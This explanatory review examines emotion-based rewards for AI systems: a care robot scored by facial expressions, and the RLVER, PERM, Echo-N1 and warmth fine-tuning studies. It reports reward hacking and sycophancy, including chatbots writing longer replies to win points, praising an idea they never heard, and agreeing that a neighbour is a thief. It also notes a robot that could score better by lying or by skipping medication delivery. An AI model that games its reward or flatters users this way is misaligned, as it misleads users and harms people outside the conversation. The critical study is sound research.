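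Some effects take much longer to appear. Kingsford's example is hard exercise, during which a resident's face shows discomfort although the exercise does her good. Kingsford hypothesizes that the robot should accept the low score because she will be happier later, and those rewards will make up for it. Whether they do depends on the discount factor γ. With one step per second and γ = 0.99, a reward an hour away counts for about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its value. For a reward to keep half its value for a day, γ would have to be about 0.999992. The robot would then have to connect a morning smile with one of the many thousands of steps before it, and the resident may well smile at a nurse when the robot isn't there. Kingsford leaves open how much of this a robot could learn without further design of the reward.

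### Whether faces reveal emotion

Even if the robot knew which action had caused a smile, the smile might not mean that the resident was pleased. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that a scowl means anger, a smile means happiness and so on. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the lead author, also developed the account of affect that Aliman and Kester used in their 2019 proposal.

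In the review, a facial movement is reliable if people usually make it when they feel a given emotion, and specific if they seldom make it otherwise. An analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 people found weak reliability. The predicted face appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes on average, and its intensity correlated with measures of the emotion at 0.32. Specificity is mostly unknown, since most studies don't report how often the face appears without the emotion. In one study, 8 of 55 judo winners showed the kind of smile that supposedly reveals real happiness, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time. Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile alone.

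They also found no study that measured people's spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies. Kingsford's hope for a culture-free reward is therefore largely untested. The limited evidence available doesn't favour it, because Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as a threat.

Defenders of expression reading dispute the interpretation of the evidence more than the numbers. A later meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), found an average effect of 0.13 for complete expressions, or 0.23 when partial ones also counted, and a correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of emotion and expression. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted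 facial signals* (2023), argues that the same data show a substantial association, larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects reported in personality and social psychology. It adds that the effect would have been larger still if the meta-analysis had not excluded some kinds of study, such as those that compared people with themselves.

Other researchers argue that facial expressions can signal emotion without falling into six fixed types. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, the psychologist Jessica Tracy and her co-authors responded to the 2019 review by proposing to measure voice, head and body along with the face. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and reported 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.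 Happiness may also be one of the easier emotions to read from a face. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, it was one of only three emotions, out of 13, that actors portrayed with moderate consistency.

Both sides can be right, because a correlation of 0.3 is large for social psychology but small for judging one person at one moment. Its usefulness as a reward falls in between, since the robot can average over many visits. Suppose residents smile on 19% of the visits that please them and 10% of those that don't, and that gentle visits please them 80% of the time and rough visits 40%. Gentle visits then produce smiles 17.2% of the time and rough ones 13.6%. The robot would eventually learn that gentle visits are better, but it would need roughly 800 visits of each kind before the difference was twice its standard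 error.

Averaging doesn't help if the misleading smiles depend on what the robot does. If residents smile nervously on 25% of the rough visits that displease them, rough visits produce smiles 22.6% of the time, and more data only strengthens the robot's conclusion that rough visits are better. Such smiles are common. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which preschool children received a disappointing gift, such as broken sunglasses, and made themselves smile and say thank you. A resident who depends on the robot for her medication has more reason to be polite than those children did.

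Kingsford's face classifier was 69% accurate, but that doesn't resolve this objection. Its training pictures came from Google keyword searches for faces, and people then labelled the emotions. The accuracy figure measures agreement with those labels, not with what the people in the pictures felt.

### Penalties for displeasing behaviour

Kingsford suggests that the Social Reward Function could also restrain systems not built for companionship. Such a system would keep its usual reward, but people would watch its learned behaviour at random intervals, and it would receive a large penalty if their faces showed displeasure. This could catch behaviour its designers hadn't thought to forbid, and it wouldn't reward the system for making people smile, which is the danger in Bostrom's "Make us smile". Kingsford proposes this as future research and has not tested it.

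The size of the penalty would be hard to set. Suppose a shortcut earns the care robot 5 extra points a night and people watch one night in 100. The penalty has to exceed 500 points to make the shortcut a net loss, or 2,500 if the classifier notices only one displeased face in five. A false alarm would incur the same penalty, and the YouTube clips suggest that ordinary scenes would cause many. Kingsford also wants the observers not to know they are judging, so that they react naturally. Cui and colleagues list recording people's reactions without consent as a possible misuse of their own method. They obtained consent to record, kept the purpose vague and explained it afterwards, which would be hard to do with people who live alongside a robot.

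The observers can also react only to what they see and understand. A facial reward can register that a resident recoils when the robot takes her arm, which a record of "tablet taken" and "asleep" leaves out, but it doesn't capture why she reacts. If the robot tells her that her daughter is coming tomorrow, she smiles whether or not it is true, so the robot earns the same reward for a lie as for the truth. *Context Reconsidered* illustrates how much the meaning of an expression depends on its circumstances with a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams, whose face means something different once the viewer learns that she has just beaten her sister at the U.S. Open.

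The score doesn't include harm to anyone off camera. Kingsford proposes combining many people's rewards with a function that gives less and less credit for making contented people happier and counts misery more heavily. For the ten people who watched the film of the fast night round, tripling the one negative total would change the sum from +1 to −15. Such a function would protect the anxious resident if the robot visits her. A resident in the far wing whom it never visits has a total of 0, so if she dislikes being woken, the robot scores better by leaving her without her tablets than by waking her to deliver them.

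## Rewarding a chatbot for a simulated user's mood

A reward based on facial expressions needs a real person in front of a camera, but a chatbot can be trained with simulated people. In July 2025, researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent published *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which describes "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". One language model plays an upset user and estimates that user's mood, and another is rewarded for improving it. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had built the simulated user to test chatbots.

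### One training dialogue

Before the conversation, a language model creates a character from a few personality traits and some sentences the character might say to a friend. It gives the character a name, age, gender, occupation, habits and way of speaking. It then writes a background story with a hidden intention, something the character wants from the conversation but may not reveal. The story sets out which kinds of reply will raise the character's mood and which will lower it.

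In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the simulated user plays a character whose idea the boss dismissed at a meeting. The character's hidden intention is to receive sincere praise and feel that the other person is determined to help. The simulated user begins by mentioning that the idea was poorly received, and the chatbot offers to listen.

The simulator then works through five steps. It notes what the chatbot was trying to express, whether this fits the hidden intention, what the character is thinking and how the character feels about the reply. Finally, it scores the change in the character's mood from −10 to +10 and adds this to a running total from 0 to 100. The notes and the new total shape the character's next message.

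The user goes on to complain of not being taken seriously, asks what to do, and admits to still lacking confidence. The chatbot responds by praising the user's courage and honesty, which matches the hidden intention. Suppose the score started at 50 and the four replies changed it by +3, +5, +6 and +9. The final score, e_T, is 73, and the reward is

r = e_T / 100 = 0.73

A dialogue ends early if the score falls to 0. A user whose score reaches 100 says thank you and goodbye. Otherwise the conversation continues for up to ten turns, although the appendix gives the training limit as eight.

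In RLVER, a language model in effect carries out the two steps that Aliman and Kester's equation left unspecified. It infers a mental state from an event, then converts that state to a number. The simulated character has a past and a situation but no body, so the number is the model's estimate, from text, of what such a person would feel.

### How the reward changes the chatbot

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. They compared two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes replies more likely when a dialogue earns more than expected, and limits how far one update can change the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) runs several dialogues from the same starting point and compares each reward with the group's average:

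Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean) / standard deviation

RLVER used groups of four dialogues. If the rewards are 0.73, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.57, the mean is 0.70 and the values of A are about 0.23, −0.77, 1.54 and −1.00. Training makes the replies in the third dialogue considerably more likely and those in the fourth less likely.

In these experiments, one reward covers the whole dialogue, so a clumsy reply gets credit for the good ones around it. *MICA* (2026), a later method for long supportive conversations, addresses this credit assignment problem by giving each turn its own reward.

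Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the chatbot that had to write out private reasoning before each reply. These versions received no reward if they broke the required format.

### Scores on the simulator

| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Users reaching 100 | Users ending below 10 | Chit-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
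| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

The Sentient Benchmark score is the simulated users' average final mood in the test dialogues. The best RLVER model scored close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. In chit-chat, where the simulated users wanted everyday conversation, it improved but stayed 21 points behind Gemini, so part of what it learned was specific to comforting upset users.

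The training had little effect on the best model's other abilities. Its scores fell from 77.8 to 76.6 in mathematics and from 70.4 to 68.6 in following instructions, while its coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0.

Wang and colleagues also built a harder simulator, which revealed less about its needs and responded well only to replies that addressed its hidden intention. Its mood rose after 33.1% of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary simulator. Chatbots trained on the harder simulator did worse. On the ordinary benchmark, the PPO model with reasoning scored 66.4 instead of 79.2, and the one without reasoning scored 19.8 instead of 61.7. Even on a benchmark that used the harder simulator, the models trained on the ordinary one did better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak chatbot too little positive feedback to learn what works.

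In the same experiment, the score depended on the simulated user's temperament. The best model scored 79.2 with the ordinary simulator and 59.6 with the harder one. An old woman who rarely says what is troubling her may behave more like the harder one. According to Wang and colleagues, the ordinary simulator can respond well to general encouragement that doesn't address its goal, so a chatbot trained on it can earn rewards without working out what is wrong.

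### Praise without grounds

Wang and colleagues checked for one form of reward hacking, in which a chatbot earns more reward by writing longer replies. The models with reasoning didn't depend on this. The one trained with PPO wrote less than its counterpart at first, and its replies grew longer only after it was already scoring higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method resists reward hacking, but a chatbot can also please people with short, false replies.

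In the paper's second version of the conversation about the meeting, the model without reasoning suggests that it and the user "grab a bite later", although it can't eat, and tells the user "you've got a solid idea, really sharp stuff", without having heard the idea. The simulated user replies that the support has helped a lot. The training prompt encourages such replies by describing the user as a friend and instructing the chatbot to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. The reward does not check whether the praise is deserved or whether the chatbot can do what it suggests.

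The hidden intentions create a similar incentive. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants to hear that they are not at fault, and in 57 they want praise for specific actions. Suppose a resident's daughter has shouted at a nurse and wants to hear that she did nothing wrong. A chatbot that agrees with her scores higher whether or not the nurse deserved it, and the nurse's feelings don't affect the score because the nurse isn't in the conversation. This rewards sycophancy, which researchers have also measured in chatbots trained for warmth.

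The variety of users gives some protection against flattery. In another 66 scenarios the user wants a critical analysis of the problem, and in 66 more the user wants help with self-reflection, so a chatbot that flattered everyone would lose points. But a chatbot that can tell these users apart could criticise the ones who want criticism and flatter the rest.

Reward hacking can be common when a language model awards the points. *OdysSim* (2026) trains models to imitate human behaviour, and its detector initially flagged roughly 20% to 25% of outputs as attempts to exploit the judge. The rate fell to nearly zero after a penalty was introduced, though this counts only the hacking that the detector recognises. The judges subtracted points for mistakes, so the model could also score better with short, generic replies that contained little to check. A test for excessive length alone would miss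 this.

### What "verifiable" means

In mathematics and coding, a reward is verifiable if a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code. RLVER uses the word in a weaker sense. The simulator outputs its reasoning, so a reader can check whether a change in score follows from the character's story, such as whether a lonely character would welcome an invitation to a meal. But the reader can't compare the score with a real person's mood, because the character is simulated. Wang and colleagues also call the scores deterministic, but a calculation that always gives the same answer can still be wrong.

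The score's meaning is also unclear, because the simulator's instructions define "emotion" as a mixture of how much the character enjoys the conversation and how engaged they are in it. These can move in opposite directions, since someone soothed almost to sleep may feel better while becoming less engaged. *EIBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, scores anger and trust separately. Under its simulator's instructions, one nice line should not change either score much.

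Zhang and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for the simulator. The best is a small test in which four people read 100 dialogue contexts and judged whether the character's mood should rise or fall. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with each other 78.5%. This is good evidence that the simulator usually gets the direction right for a fictional character. The test doesn't check the size of the change, although the reward treats +9 as three times as good as +3.

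Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.82 between the mood score and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of relationships such as those between counsellors and clients. Wang and colleagues cite this as support for the score's "psychological fidelity". However, DeepSeek-V3, the language model that played the simulated users, filled in the questionnaire instead of clients, rating the inner thoughts that the simulator had written for those users. The correlation therefore shows mainly that the model's thoughts and scores are consistent with each other.

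Zhang and colleagues ran the benchmark with four different models as the simulator. The resulting chatbot rankings correlated with each other at 0.84 or higher, so the order doesn't depend much on which model plays the user. It could still reflect assumptions that language models share.

By default, DeepSeek-V3 plays the users in both RLVER's training and its evaluation. The test characters are new, but the chatbot has practised on the model that plays and scores them. A score of 79.2 therefore partly measures how well the chatbot has learned what this model scores highly, and finding out how much requires other tests.

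### Tests by other researchers

*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026), by a different team, tested the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, a benchmark of difficult social situations in which a language model scores the answers from 0 to 100. RLVER scored 61.8 and its base model 60.1. The best of eight runs of the base model reached 61.6, so chance could account for most of the difference.

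Wang, Zheng and colleagues' own method scored 66.6, but they did not retrain RLVER on the data they used for it, so the comparison between the two methods is uneven. This matters less when comparing RLVER with its base model, since neither had trained on those data. RLVER could still have been at a disadvantage if the test didn't use the prompt it was trained with.

In September 2026, Huang, Han and colleagues retested RLVER in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, using three newer or larger models as judges. They mark only MICA's results as their own reproduction, so the RLVER scores presumably come from the released model. The table gives the base model's score, then RLVER's. EMPA, another benchmark with simulated users, measures whether a whole conversation improves the user's state.

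| Judge | Sentient Benchmark | EQ-Bench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 → 46.5 | 42.5 → 44.2 | 15.4 → 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 → 53.1 | 43.4 → 44.0 | 16.0 → 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 → 65.0 | 32.1 → 32.0 | 23.0 → 19.2 |

RLVER still shows a large improvement on the Sentient Benchmark with a different judge, so it learned more than the peculiarities of DeepSeek-V3. But its scores there are well below 79.2, and the improvement mostly disappears on the other benchmarks. On EMPA, RLVER did better than its base model with one judge and worse with two.

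The detailed EQ-Bench3 results suggest that warmth did carry over. RLVER's replies scored higher for warmth in all four evaluations, by 0.4 to 1.1 points out of 20. Scores for sounding human rose in two and fell in two. These differences are small, and some are within the variation between runs, but they are consistent with a model that has learned to sound warmer without becoming much better at handling social situations.

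EQ-Bench3 also uses a language model as its judge, and changing the judge shifts the scores far more than RLVER's training does. A weak result on EQ-Bench3 doesn't prove that people wouldn't benefit from talking to the chatbot.

### Simulated users and real people

Huang and colleagues also asked 15 people with backgrounds in psychology to choose between anonymous replies from RLVER, MICA and their own method, CARE. They chose RLVER's replies 24.6% of the time, MICA's 23.9% and CARE's 51.5%. The test didn't include the base model, so it can't show whether RLVER's training improved the replies.

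The human comparison does give a rough check on the simulator. MICA scored 18 to 32 points higher than RLVER on the Sentient Benchmark, depending on the judge, yet people chose the two about equally often. The comparison isn't exact, because people judged single replies and the benchmark scores whole conversations. CARE came first with both the simulator and the people, so the simulated scores are of some use, but a large difference in those scores may matter little to a human reader.

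One version of CARE used RLVER's training procedure but replaced the simulated user's mood as the reward with a score for each reply. It scored replies against criteria suited to that point in the conversation, using a model trained partly on human preferences. This version scored between 91 and 99 on the Sentient Benchmark, far above the chatbot trained on the mood score. One likely reason is that a single score at the end gives little guidance about which replies helped. These are the developers' own results, and other researchers would need to repeat them.

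The 15 judges read other people's conversations, and the 68 participants in the PERM user study did not see RLVER's replies. Neither study measured how people felt after talking to an RLVER chatbot about their own problems. A suitable trial would randomly assign people to RLVER or its base model and ask about their mood afterwards and again some days later.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that simulated users can be misleading. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared them with people in the United States who used AI agents to complete tasks. On the hardest tasks, the agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On a set of easier tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct errors in both directions. The pattern may be different for emotional support,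 but there the simulator can't be checked against a completed task.

*Lost in Simulation* chose American participants because language models lean towards Western, English-speaking culture, so the simulated users should have resembled Americans most closely. RLVER's characters have ages, genders and occupations, but the instructions for creating them don't call for religion or cultural background. A chatbot could therefore complete its training without encountering a simulated user upset about, for example, missing a Ramadan meal.

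Wang and colleagues report results by algorithm and skill, not by the characters' age or gender. Researchers could easily compare ages in simulation by running the same scenario with a character aged 30 and again with one aged 85. If the older character ended with a lower score, the chatbot might have treated her worse, or the simulator might have been making older characters harder to cheer up. Researchers would have to ask real residents to find out which.

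## Rewarding both sides of a supportive conversation

RLVER's reward depends only on the simulated user's mood, which a chatbot can improve without understanding the user. In their January 2026 paper *PERM*, which included one of the tests of RLVER, Wang, Zheng and colleagues designed a reward that also scores how well the chatbot understands the user and how well it expresses that understanding.

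### The empathy cycle

The design follows the work of the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard, who also created the relationship questionnaire used to check RLVER's simulated users. *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) divides empathy into three phases. In resonation, the listener responds inwardly to what the other person is going through. In expression, the listener tries to convey this understanding. In reception, the other person becomes aware of being understood. That person's reply gives the listener some idea of whether they felt understood, and the cycle begins again. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) drew on this account in a meta-analysis of empathy in psychotherapy.

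Suppose a resident tells the night nurse that today would have been her late husband's birthday. The nurse may sense how lonely she is but say nothing for fear of making her cry. Or the nurse may say something kind that the resident mistakes for a hint to go back to sleep. Barrett-Lennard calls such losses between phases of empathy "slippage", and because of them he expected measurements from different phases to correlate moderately at best. *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (Barrett-Lennard, 1993) reports that clients' ratings of their therapists' empathy usually correlated only weakly with outside judges' ratings and with the therapists' own. This is a good reason to score the phases separately.

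### The formula

A chatbot trained with PERM first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, grades these texts from 1 to 5 for each phase:

| Score | Text graded | What earns the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| Resonation, r_res | Analysis | Explaining why the event matters so much to this person |
| Expression, r_exp | Reply | Precise, memorable language that suits her |
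| Reception, r_rec | Reply | She would feel moved and eager to continue |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues convert the grades to a scale from 0 to 1 and take their harmonic mean:

r_emp = 3 / (1/r_res + 1/r_exp + 1/r_rec)

The same model then acts as a "bystander" and rates the reply's usefulness, clarity, concision, objectivity and accuracy. This score, b, also runs from 0 to 1, and anything short of a perfect score lowers the reward:

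r = r_emp + 0.5 × (b − 1)

A separate penalty discourages very long replies.

Suppose the care robot analyzes the grieving resident's situation excellently and words its reply beautifully, but the reply recites details from her file, which she would find creepy. The grades are 5, 5 and 1, which become 1, 1 and 0.2 when divided by 5. Their harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 5) = 0.43, whereas their ordinary mean would be 0.73. If the bystander score is 0.6, the penalty is 0.2 and the final reward is 0.23.

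The harmonic mean is low because it averages reciprocals, and the reciprocal of a small number is large. With a reception score of 0.2, even perfect scores for the supporter can't raise the harmonic mean above 0.43. A plainer reply with 0.6 on all three scores would get 0.6 from either mean. The creepy reply therefore ranks above the plainer one under the ordinary mean but below it under the harmonic mean. Aliman and Kester's weighted sum has the same weakness as the ordinary mean.

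The bystander score doesn't have the same protection, because it is outside the harmonic mean. A reply with perfect empathy scores and a bystander score of 0 still earns 0.5, while a reply that the resident finds creepy earns 0.43 even with a perfect bystander score.

### Results of the training

Wang, Zheng and colleagues used EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection of conversations between a seeker and a supporter that covers 32 emotions. GPT-4o added a fuller scenario and a short persona to each conversation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same base model that RLVER used, on 3,000 samples. Each sample used only the seeker's first message, so the chatbot never received a reaction to its reply.

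The chatbot's EQ-Bench3 score rose from 60.1 to 66.6, compared with 62.3 after training with a leading general-purpose reward model. Training the chatbot to imitate the human replies in the collection lowered its score to 38.2. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the uneven quality of those replies, but the benchmark is scored by a language model, which may also give higher scores to text that reads like a language model's.

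They removed one score at a time from the reward and repeated the training to find out which parts mattered. "Practical skill" in this table is the benchmark's measure of how well a reply balances emotional understanding with suitable guidance.

| Reward | Overall (0–100) | Warmth (0–20) | Practical skill (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PERM | 66.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| Without resonation | 62.3 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
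| Without expression | 66.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Without reception | 65.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Without bystander | 64.9 | 13.1 | 12.5 |

Removing the resonation score lowered performance the most. One reason may be that EQ-Bench3 scenarios can require the model to describe what the people involved are thinking and feeling, which is close to what this score trains. Removing the seeker's score lowered the result by only 1 point. When Huang and colleagues retested PERM, its EQ-Bench3 results had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.6 points across three runs, depending on the judge. The ablation is therefore weak evidence that a reward needs to include both sides.

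The expression score may have had a small effect simply because its judge graded the wrong text. The published prompt tells the judge to grade the assistant's "analysis", but the formula requires a grade for the reply. This mismatch could also be just an error in the appendix.

The bystander penalty worked roughly as intended. Without it, warmth increased but practical skill fell. Wang, Zheng and colleagues saw the chatbot produce fawning replies that didn't solve the user's problem. The penalty's weight mattered less, since the overall score was 66.2 with a weight of 0.1 and 66.4 with a weight of 1.

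None of these experiments compared the harmonic mean with an ordinary mean. CARE, Huang and colleagues' method, uses a weighted sum, in which one kind of empathy can compensate for another, and it outscored PERM on all three of their benchmarks. The two methods differ in too many other ways for this result to show which kind of mean is better, but a reward can evidently work well without the harmonic mean.

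Huang and colleagues' retest also shows how far PERM's improvement carries over to other tasks. Each entry gives the base model's score, then PERM's:

| Judge | EQ-Bench3 | Sentient Benchmark | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 → 49.1 | 9.1 → 9.6 | 15.4 → 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 → 47.1 | 7.6 → 9.3 | 16.0 → 14.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1 → 34.9 | 31.9 → 27.3 | 23.0 → 17.3 |

The gain on EQ-Bench3 appears with all three judges, but shrinks or disappears in longer conversations with simulated users. RLVER showed nearly the opposite pattern. Each method seems to help mainly on tests that resemble its training.

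Wang, Zheng and colleagues also asked 68 people, aged 18 to 68, to choose between pairs of replies. They report a preference of about 70% for PERM, but only the better results were that high. The results ranged from 50.0% to 72.2%, depending on the question, the scenarios and what PERM was compared with, and had margins of error of about 10 points. The 50.0% result was a tie with the general-purpose reward model, when participants were asked which reply showed more empathy in the EmpatheticDialogues scenarios. Participants judged replies to people in written scenarios and were not seeking support themselves.

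### Stated preference and momentary need

PERM's personas include little more than a name, age, gender and occupation, which gives the chatbot few clues to what someone needs at a given moment. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, December 2025) describes a companion chatbot whose reward depends on a profile of the user inferred from the conversation. The paper argues that people can't reliably report which kind of empathy they need. For example, someone may say she likes enthusiastic, expressive replies but prefer calm, practical advice when she is under stress. A reward based on her stated preference would then give high scores to the wrong replies.

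Echo-N1 uses a language model trained to judge empathy. This judge reads the recent conversation, infers the user's profile and current needs, and compares the chatbot's reply with a reference reply. The chatbot gets a point only if its reply is better. A second judge rewards it for sounding human. This kind of reward could adapt much faster than Aliman and Kester's goal function, which matters because a resident's needs can change within an evening.

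Zhang, Sun and colleagues' argument is plausible for answers to a questionnaire, but riskier for what a person asks for in the moment. In one of their examples, a student preparing for an exam complains of breaking down from all the memorization. The judge infers that the student wants the pain acknowledged rather than a solution, and it prefers a reply that calls the memorizing torture and offers some music. The student might also have welcomed a better way to memorize. Similarly, a resident who says "Leave me alone" may really want company, but the judge that infers this would also decide whether the robot was right to stay. A safer design would use inferred needs to choose the robot's tone and topic, and treat a refusal as binding.

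Inferred profiles could also lead to unequal treatment. Suppose an immigrant resident gives short answers because she is speaking her second language. If the judge infers that she is reserved, it will reward brief, cool replies to her and warm ones to her talkative neighbour. The rewards could be equally high for both residents, so comparing average rewards by group would not reveal the unequal treatment.

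To build the judge, Zhang, Sun and colleagues had the annotator behind each dialogue check the inferences about what the user needed, which is closer to asking the seeker than anything in PERM's training. The judge picked the better reply 93.3% of the time on dialogues like those in its training, but only 69.0% when another model had written the replies. A choice counted only if the judge picked correctly with the two replies in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

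Accuracy on such tests poorly predicted how well a judge worked as a reward. A different reward model, which gives each reply a single number, scored higher on both tests, at 98.0% and 78.3%. But when Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a chatbot with it, the replies grew until they reached the maximum length. The reward model had learned that good replies were often long, so the chatbot got higher scores by writing longer ones. Comparing each reply with a reference delayed the problem but didn't eliminate it.

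Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 scenarios with simulated users, while its base model succeeded in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored this test and had also written and graded much of the training material for the empathy judge, so the result may partly reflect Gemini's criteria for empathy. On a separate test of abilities such as recalling the conversation and keeping track of who is speaking, Echo-N1 scored 34.5, compared with 45.5 for the base model. This loss matters for a companion that is supposed to know its user, although most of it came from an earlier training stage.

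### One model in every role

PERM's three scores are meant to represent both the supporter and the seeker, but GPT-4o-mini produces all of them, so it can make the same mistake on both sides. If it wrongly assumes that widows want cheering up, it may approve an analysis based on that assumption, rate a cheerful reply highly, and predict that a widowed resident will be pleased. The harmonic mean penalises disagreement between the two sides, but in this case all three scores could be 1, which would make the mean 1 as well.

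Language models aren't necessarily bad judges of empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025), three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated 200 real conversations. Corrected for chance, the experts' median agreement with each other was 0.58, and their agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.60. The experts agreed well on visible features, such as practical advice (0.77), but poorly on whether a reply showed understanding of the seeker's experience (0.29).

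These experts were also outsiders. One set of questions asked them to estimate how understood the other person would feel after reading the reply, which PERM's reception judge also has to guess. Barrett-Lennard's evidence suggests that outside judges and clients often disagree, so a model can match the experts and still be wrong about how understood the resident feels.

In one of PERM's own examples, a mother enjoying a rare quiet moment writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The trained chatbot calls such moments "a little bittersweet" and tells her she deserves this peace. Wang, Zheng and colleagues consider this deeper empathy because they reason that she must be exhausted. She may be, but if she is simply content, she could find the reply presumptuous.

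The empathy cycle also needs another turn, in which the seeker's response shows whether she felt understood. PERM stops after one reply, and Echo-N1 trains each reply on a fixed conversation history. *MICA* comes closer to a cycle. It rewards a reply for reducing a simulated user's unmet needs and then continues the conversation, but the relationship ends with the simulation.

Barrett-Lennard thought that a close relationship has a character of its own, a "we" with shared meanings that neither person has alone. After a year of night visits, a resident may find a joke she shares with her nurse about the tea more comforting than any well-crafted sentence. None of these rewards represents that shared history. PERM comes closest with its top grade for reception, which requires the user to feel eager to continue. The robot might therefore get a lower grade if a resident feels comforted and falls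 asleep than if she stays awake talking.

### People outside the conversation

Despite its name, the bystander score doesn't represent other people affected by the conversation. Suppose the resident says that her neighbour has stolen her cardigan. A sympathetic but noncommittal reply scores 0.8 for resonation, 0.8 for expression and 0.6 for reception, for a harmonic mean of 0.72. If the robot agrees that the neighbour is a thief, reception rises to 1 and the mean to 0.86. The bystander judge would have to deduct more than 27 of its 100 points to cancel the gain. It might, since it is instructed to be objective and accurate, but it has only the resident's account.

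The neighbour is not part of the conversation, but she could lose her good name, which would make her a patient in the moral dyad. Annotators could provide a more independent check. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) evaluates emotional support by more than users' preferences. Two annotators from a professional counselling programme coded 60 replies for the paper without seeing the language models' ratings. Such annotators could catch a reply that pleases the resident by encouraging a false accusation. But the harm to the neighbour would affect what the robot learns only if the reward included a term for it.

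## Training chatbots for warmth and the effect on accuracy

RLVER and PERM make a chatbot more empathetic by scoring its replies. A developer can also give it warm replies to imitate, which is simpler and doesn't require judging anyone's feelings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether chatbots trained this way still answer questions correctly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026).

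### How the models learned to sound warm

Ibrahim and colleagues selected 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They divided the selection equally among six types, such as factual questions, advice and code. They used GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies to sound like a close and supportive friend. They instructed it to add empathy, reassurance and words like "we" without changing the meaning or the facts. The researchers checked 50 rewritten replies by hand.

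They used these replies to fine-tune five models: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples. It usually minimises the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | all earlier words)

Here N is the number of words in the example reply, and p is the probability that the model gives to the next word, wᵢ. The loss falls as the model gives the warm reply a higher probability. In the reply "I'm so sorry you're worried, the dose is 5 milligrams," the number is one of ten words, and the loss has no separate term for whether it is correct.

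Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with a score that compares how likely a text is after phrases like "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer than the originals. Most of the increase in warmth came in the first two passes through the training data, so the researchers tested the models at that point.

### Questions from sad and mistaken users

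The models answered questions from four tests. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded to be about a user's relative. The researchers used 500 questions from each of these. The fourth test has 125 questions that prompt a model to promote disinformation, such as conspiracy theories. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with human grades on a sample.

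Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence or two about the user to each question. The user might be happy, sad or angry; feel close to the chatbot, look up to it or treat it as a tool; or have a lot or a little at stake. Together with the unmodified question, this made nine versions. Each version also had a second form in which the user stated a false belief about the answer, for a total of 18. Comparing the two forms helps distinguish sycophancy from ignorance, because a model that doesn't know the answer should get both wrong.

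### Percentage points and percentages

| Question | Warm models' error rate minus the originals' (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No added context | 7.43 |
| With any emotion | 8.87 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With admiration for the chatbot | 5.24 |
| With a false belief | 11 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

On the separate tests, the error rate rose by 8.6 points for MedQA, 8.4 for TruthfulQA, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for TriviaQA.

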